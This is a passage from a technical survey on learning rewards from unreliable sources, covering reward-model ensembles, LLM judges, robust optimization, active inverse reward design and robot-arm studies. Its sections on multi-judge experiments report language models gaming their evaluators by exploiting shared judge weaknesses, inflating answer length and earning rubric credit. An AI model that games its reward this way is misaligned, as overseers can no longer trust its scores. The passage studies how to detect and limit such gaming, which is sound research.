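| $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ | $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
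|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 |

The second ensemble's members disagree 100 times as much, but the variance of their average error is about one-ninth as large. A variance penalty would mostly lower the scores of responses rated by the more reliable ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so the learner needs outside evidence.

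Optimisation makes shared errors worse because it looks for responses that score highly, including those that all the models overrate. Afrin and Shihab analyse a system that generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$, the expected loss in quality compared with the best of the $K$ responses is at most

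$$2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

Going from 16 to 256 responses raises this limit by about 41%. Adding models to the ensemble lowers $v$, but not below the variance of the shared error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging can still help. It proves that improvements under a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on the original model's responses. It also derives how quickly an average of reward models converges as more models are added. These models can, for example, come from separate training runs. Averaging them removes the differences between runs, but not a mistake that every run learns from the same data.

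### Tests with several judges

Recent experiments often use language models as judges instead of training reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on the judgements of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising, apparently because the model had learned to exploit weaknesses that the evaluators shared.

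Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical and scientific questions. Judges scored its answers using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257. Training with one judge gave scores between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Training with the average of two judges' ratings gave 0.307, between the scores from training with each of those judges alone (0.296 and 0.338).

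Disagreement between the ratings became useful when the researchers stopped training on disputed answers. If an answer's two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so that it had no effect on the update. This excluded about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. A variance penalty would instead have discouraged the disputed answers.

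Their best version also gave more weight to judges with confident ratings, and reached 0.364. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best ensemble scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was one of the training judges for some ensembles, so part of the HealthBench gain could reflect its preferences. The gain on GPQA Diamond, which has definite answers, was much smaller.

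The judges in the same experiments probably share a bias towards long answers. On a sample of 1,000 medical questions, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with one of four judges, the average was between 3,016 and 4,742 characters, depending on the judge. With the judge that led to the longest answers, 97% of answers reached the length limit and the score fell below that of the untrained model. If all the judges favour long answers, their agreement will not expose the bias. An explicit length penalty corrected it for GPT-4o-mini, where answers shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. However, the researchers had to know about the bias to write the penalty.

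Judges can also share an error because they use the same rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Scale AI trained a model against one judge and checked the results with three judges from different model families. Using a stronger training judge greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, cases in which the model received credit that the other judges would have refused. It also did not help when the rubric left out important faults. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original, whose answers were less complete but more accurate, concise and relevant.

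### Protecting against rewards that no model proposes

A designer can guard against shared errors by planning for rewards outside the ensemble. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with a single input reward and a reference policy. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the input reward in the situations the reference policy visits, and train the agent to do well under the worst of them.

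If the true reward is in this set, its improvement over the reference policy is at least

$$\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the policy's gain in the input reward and $\chi^2$ measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy.

For example, a policy with $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$ has a guaranteed improvement of 0.46 at $\rho = 0.9$ but −0.52 at $\rho = 0.4$, where a cautious agent would keep the reference policy. The correlation puts no limit on the true reward in places the reference policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid those places, whether they contain lava or pots of gold.

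Choosing $\rho$, like choosing $\beta$, means assuming how informative the input reward is. If the actual correlation is lower than assumed, the true reward is outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen $\rho$ ranged from 0.3 in a traffic simulation to 0.9 in a glucose monitoring simulation.

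The tests covered five environments, with five random seeds each. In the traffic simulation, for example, the input reward favours high speeds while the true reward favours short commutes. The method had higher worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalises departures from the reference policy, and its true returns were competitive. It trains directly for the worst case, so its higher worst-case returns are less surprising. In the language-model environment, a reward-model ensemble gained only a little true reward over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

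The researchers worried that such a broad set would make the agent too cautious, so they also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. This reduced unnecessary caution and worked better when the evaluation used the same features, but performance declined when the true reward included others. In the pandemic simulation, for instance, the true reward included a political cost that was missing from the input reward, and the narrower set no longer protected against such unforeseen features.

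Caution can also be wasted when a set of rewards looks wide but many of its members lead to the same behaviour. For example, if two actions lead to the same next state, rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 favour the second action by 0.3, and so do rewards of 0.4 and 0.7. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that a search for the worst reward can waste many steps moving between equivalent rewards. Their method keeps one reward from each equivalent group.

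Across eight tasks, including simulated walking, Atari games and a robotic hand, removing the equivalents raised the average return by 17.6% with one way of defining the set and 39.0% with another. The largest gain was on a simulated running robot, whose return rose from 1,583 to 3,288. In theory, the removal does not change the worst-case value of any policy, so the improvement comes from a more efficient search, not from assuming that the input reward is more informative.

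### Spreading behaviour instead of taking the minimum

Worst-case planning gives no guidance if every option is unacceptable under some reward. Suppose one reward assigns 1 to toast and 0 to cake, and another does the reverse. The worst case is 0 for both dishes. If the rewards are equally likely, the average is 0.5 for both, so averaging does not help either.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to cover the plausible rewards. Their method, ROSA, draws $n$ responses, finds the highest score among them under each reward function, and averages these scores:

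$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\ldots,y_n \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{i \le n} R(y_i)\Big]$$

With two draws, a policy that always chooses toast scores 0.5. One that chooses each dish half the time scores 0.75, because there is a 75% chance that at least one draw is the dish a given reward favours. If the reward that favours toast has an 80% probability, the best policy chooses toast 80% of the time with two draws and about 59% with five.

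One experiment compared ROSA with cautious ensembles on maths problems. Each problem had a panel of eight judges, and each judge accepted only one answer. Six, three or one of the judges had the correct answer, and the learner did not know which. ROSA was more robust than training on the average of the judges' scores, the minimum, or the average minus the standard deviation.

A calculation that is not in the paper suggests why the cautious rules did badly. This is the score they give to the correct answer:

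| Judges with the correct answer | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 |

An answer that every judge rejects scores 0 under all three rules. The minimum therefore never distinguishes the correct answer from nonsense. When only three judges are correct, subtracting the standard deviation ranks the correct answer below nonsense. The plain average still ranks it first if the other five judges accept different wrong answers.

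ROSA has no special protection against shared errors. If those five judges all accept the same wrong answer, the best policy with two draws gives that answer 62.5% of the time. ROSA's objective also counts only the best of several responses, which suits a user who can see them all and pick one. But suppose a robot has only enough flour for one dish. If it chose between toast and cake at random, it would serve the wrong one half the time, so it would do better to ask Alice first.

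## Can the learner find out which source is wrong?

Most of the methods so far assume in advance how reliable each source is. A learner would not need this assumption if it could find out from further evidence which source is wrong. It can look for signs of error in the input itself, compare several kinds of feedback, or ask questions.

### Estimating reliability from the input

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup close to a person. She pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. Keeping a wide distribution over the weights does not prevent this, because no reward in the distribution includes distance from people.

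The researchers' solution is to check whether any candidate reward explains the push well. If the person had wanted the cup nearer the table, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, develop this idea into a general method. The robot treats the rationality parameter $\beta$ as unknown and learns it together with the weights:

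$$P(\theta, \beta \mid u) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\, P(\theta, \beta)$$

Here $u$ is the person's input. The estimated $\beta$ is the robot's *situational confidence*, which is low when even the best candidate reward explains the input badly. Doubling the weights has the same effect on behaviour as doubling $\beta$, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make values of $\beta$ comparable.

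An invented example shows the effect. A person can guide the arm along three paths, and the robot considers two rewards, one for staying near the table and one for taking a short route:

| Path | Near the table | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| low | 2 | 2 |
| wide | 1 | 0 |
| high | 0 | 1 |

She takes the wide path to keep the cup away from her body. If the robot fixes $\beta$ at 5 and starts with even odds, it becomes 99% sure that she cares about the table, even though her choice had a probability of only 0.7% under that reward. Suppose it also considers $\beta = 0$, which means that she chose at random, and finds both values equally plausible beforehand. It then becomes 99% sure that $\beta = 0$, and the probability of the table reward stays at about 50%. The robot can then ignore the input or stop and ask what she meant.

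### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm with a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The results depended on the instructions:

- **Keep the cup away from the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. Two came too close to the laptop, so the most likely $\beta$ for all 12 together was about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. The robot still found the correct weights.
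- **Keep the cup away from your body.** The robot had no such feature. Its probabilities stayed spread over all the weights, with very low values of $\beta$.
- **Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position.** Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot concluded with high confidence that people cared about the laptop.
- **Keep the cup close to the table.** The best path under the robot's feature went down at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration could leave the robot unsure, while all 12 together led it to the correct weights.

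The third result is a serious failure because the robot was confident and wrong. This can happen when a known feature correlates with the missing one and explains the input well enough to keep $\beta$ high.

Corrections during a task require a faster method. The robot compares the person's push $u$ with the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

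Here $k$ is the number of joints and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. For a seven-joint arm with $\lambda = 1$, a push of strength 5 gives an estimate of about 0.15 if a push of strength 1 would have been enough, and about 3.5 if a push of strength 4.9 was needed. The robot uses labelled pushes from 12 other people to convert the estimate into a probability that its features explain the push. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its feature weights.

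In a user study, 12 participants corrected the robot arm in four tasks. The robot had the relevant feature in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. Estimating $\beta$ led to significantly lower regret than holding it constant when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and there was no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated $\beta$, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the tasks or understanding them. This makes sense, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it the missing preference.

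Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. A low $\beta$ may mean that the robot lacks a feature, or that the person was careless or did not notice an easier push. The method also becomes less sensitive as the robot considers more complex rewards, because one of them will usually explain a single input fairly well. The robot then needs many varied inputs before it can tell that no reward explains them all.

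Two given reward functions provide even less evidence. If one favours toast and the other cake, a low $\beta$ for either source would explain the conflict equally well, so the learner needs other information to identify the unreliable source.

### Learning from several types of feedback

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate likelihood for each type. The probability of a rating depends on where a path's total reward falls among a set of cut-off points, which need not be evenly spaced. The probability of a stop rises with the value the agent has recently lost through poor actions. With the person's strictness set to 1, an accumulated loss of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a stop at that step, and a loss of 2 gives 86%.

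The exact reward distribution would take too long to compute, so a neural network approximates it. For each state and action, it outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. Training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log P(D_m \mid R)\big] - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P)$$

where $D_m$ is the feedback of type $m$, $P$ is the prior and $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ sets how strongly the prior counts. The sum favours rewards that explain all the feedback. A further term keeps the rewards consistent with the network's estimates of long-term value.

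The researchers tested the method with simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three control problems. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. The table shows the best single type and the combination of all four, first with a set amount of each type and then with the same total amount of feedback for every learner:

| Environment | Best single type | All four | Best single type, equal total | All four, equal total |
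|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 112 |

In the other two control problems, all four types together scored at least 98 either way. In the grids, much of the advantage came from having more feedback. When the total amount of feedback was equal, all four types together did no better than the best single type, and in two of the grids they did worse. Some pairs of types still worked well, and one scored 99 in the grid with a cliff.

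### When one of the likelihoods is wrong

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner misjudges a source. For comparisons, the learner assumed $\beta = 5$ when the actual value was 0.01, and for demonstrations it assumed 10 when the actual value was 0.1. The researchers also added noise to the ratings that the learner did not expect, and made the simulated person much less likely to stop the agent than the learner assumed. The table gives the scores in the cliff, sparse and trap grids, in that order:

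| Source with the wrong likelihood | That source alone | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47, 20, 43 | 90, 90, 92 |
| Demonstrations | 15, 10, 43 | 38, 50, 73 |
| Ratings | 30, 30, 36 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Stops | 29, 20, 46 | 100, 90, 100 |
| All of them | – | 43, 50, 54 |

These are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points. The combined learner still performed well with wrong likelihoods for comparisons, ratings or stops. A wrong likelihood for demonstrations was much more harmful, and in the first two grids it was about as bad as having all four wrong.

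The one demonstration in these grids did so much damage even though the learner also had sound evidence from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop observations. The paper does not explain why. One likely reason is that a demonstration contains many actions, and the learner, assuming a high $\beta$, treated each as a nearly optimal choice when they were close to random.

The learner also never found out which source was wrong. Its assumptions about reliability stayed fixed, and the other sources outweighed the bad one. The researchers note that the learner could infer reliability too, but they did not have it do so in these tests. Most of the errors were random noise, which does not consistently favour any one wrong reward. A bias that affects several types of feedback, such as Alice's wish to impress her friends, would be harder to outweigh.

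### Asking the designer

A learner can also ask for the evidence it lacks. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions. Ordinary inverse reward design uses only the designer's final reward function, which reveals little about how she would rank the alternatives.

In their example, Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid a night flight. Her reward function penalises price and stops. It leads to the right flight in training, so she does not notice that she forgot night flights. The learner then offers her a choice between two reward functions that ignore stops. One would book a 6-dollar night flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but when she picks the second reward function, the learner can infer that she dislikes flying at night.

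The learner asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta^*}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta^*)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward, because people sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want toast or cake. Asking her which she wants has an expected gain of 0.94 bits if her answers follow $\beta = 5$, but only 0.16 bits if they follow $\beta = 1$.

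The designer answers some questions by choosing from a small set of reward functions, and others by setting the weights of a few features while the rest stay fixed. The formula ignores the timing of questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that future methods should consider it, so that a robot does not ask about wall paint when it should be baking a cake.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights and on a navigation task, each with 20 features and a million candidate rewards. They measured regret in 100 new environments. After about five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions reduced it further. The learner often recovered the true reward completely. However, all the answers came from a simulated designer whose $\beta$ was exactly the value the learner assumed.

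### Why the true reward must be in the support

In one of these experiments, the true reward included interactions between features, as when someone minds a stop only on a night flight. A learner that considered such rewards could infer them, even though its questions used only linear reward functions. Another learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, so the true reward was not among its candidates. The answers to its questions narrowed its distribution and made it confident in a wrong reward, but its regret in new environments remained high.

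If a learner starts by giving a reward function zero probability, no answer can raise that probability. The learner therefore needs a prior with wide support before it starts asking questions, but wider support requires more questions.

Suppose two input rewards differ on ten features. If the 1,024 recombined rewards are all equally likely and Alice always answers correctly, each yes-or-no question can rule out half of those remaining, so ten questions can identify the true reward. A learner that considers only the two inputs needs just one question, but if the true reward is one of the other 1,022, the learner will wrongly settle on whichever input better fits her answer.

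Nine extra questions may be worth asking to avoid this error, and the learner can often ask fewer. It could first ask whether either input is right about everything. If Alice says yes, one more question identifies which one. If she says no, the learner needs up to ten more. If one input is entirely right in 80% of cases, the learner asks about four questions on average. It also needs fewer questions if it will stay in one environment. For example, two are enough if all 1,024 rewards lead to only four different behaviours there.

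Real people would need more questions, partly because few could say whether a reward function is right about everything. If Alice answers correctly only 90% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least 19 questions to gain the ten bits.

Her answers could also reveal that the support is too narrow. Suppose the learner considers only the two inputs and asks her about each feature. Seven answers favour the first input and three favour the second. In the choice model from the toast and cake example, with $\beta = 5$, the odds are about 485 million to 1 for the first input, although it is wrong about three features. But if that input were right, three or more contrary answers would occur only about one time in 29,000. A learner that also estimated $\beta$ would get an estimate of about 0.85, which would reduce the odds to 30 to 1.

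This low $\beta$ is a reason to consider more rewards, though Alice may just have been careless. Repeating the three questions would help show whether she was, because a careless person would probably change some answers. If she gives the same answers again, she may have a consistent bias, or the true reward may be outside the support.

### Asking questions during use

Questions about the training environment cannot reveal the weight on a feature absent from it, such as lava, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it encounters during deployment and groups them into batches. For each batch, the learner picks a question, and the designer answers it separately for every environment. The updated distribution carries over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, using a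 worst-case or variance-penalised rule.

In simulated grid worlds, questions about a single environment brought the robot close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 answers, but never identified the true reward completely. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers. With ten environments per batch, one question was enough to identify it, but the designer had to answer that question ten times. When the designer instead gave one answer for a whole batch, the distribution never converged on a single reward.

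Liampas also introduced new features with each batch, and the robot needed about 40 answers to learn how to treat them all. But the learner's rewards had a weight for every feature from the start, including those absent from the early environments. The robot arm's problem was harder because the arm had no feature for distance from a person.

The cautious planner also had a drawback, because the robot often stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal while it was unsure of the reward. This unnecessary caution ended only when the robot had almost learned the true reward. A simulated designer again provided the answers.

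### When no question seems worth asking

When sources disagree, the learner can ask questions to which they predict different answers. Disagreement may mean that something is wrong, but two reward functions can also have different weights and still lead to the same behaviour. An error that the sources share is the more serious problem, because it doesn't make them disagree.

In the example of the pan that soap would ruin, every reward in the distribution favours soap. Knowing which reward is the true one would not change the answer the learner expects, so the two terms in the information gain formula are equal and the gain is zero.

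The same problem arises when the truth is in the support but has a very low probability. After two wrong sources at $\beta = 5$, the probability that Alice wants toast is about 0.005%. Asking her then has an expected gain of about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.94 at even odds, so the learner will ask almost anything else first. Ensembles of reward models for language models have the same problem.

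A learner that uses its own uncertainty to choose questions therefore also needs checks that do not depend on that uncertainty. It can, for example, ask about a random sample of the behaviours on which the sources agree. If the sources are wrong about 5% of these behaviours, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and 60 checks have a 95% chance. Most of the answers will only confirm what the learner already believed, so a learner that chose questions by expected information gain would not ask these.

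People can also correct the robot without being asked, as they did in the robot-arm study. This works even when the robot is certain, but someone has to notice the mistake, and they may notice it too late to save the pan.

A further source helps most if its errors have different causes from those of the original sources. Alice's friend, who only repeats what Alice says, would confirm the mistake about soap, while the pan's care instructions might reveal it. If a check is wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, it will miss about a tenth of the errors that the original sources share. The learner can use the result only if it already gives some probability to a reward that penalises soap on that pan. Otherwise it can only lower its confidence and ask someone to add what is missing.
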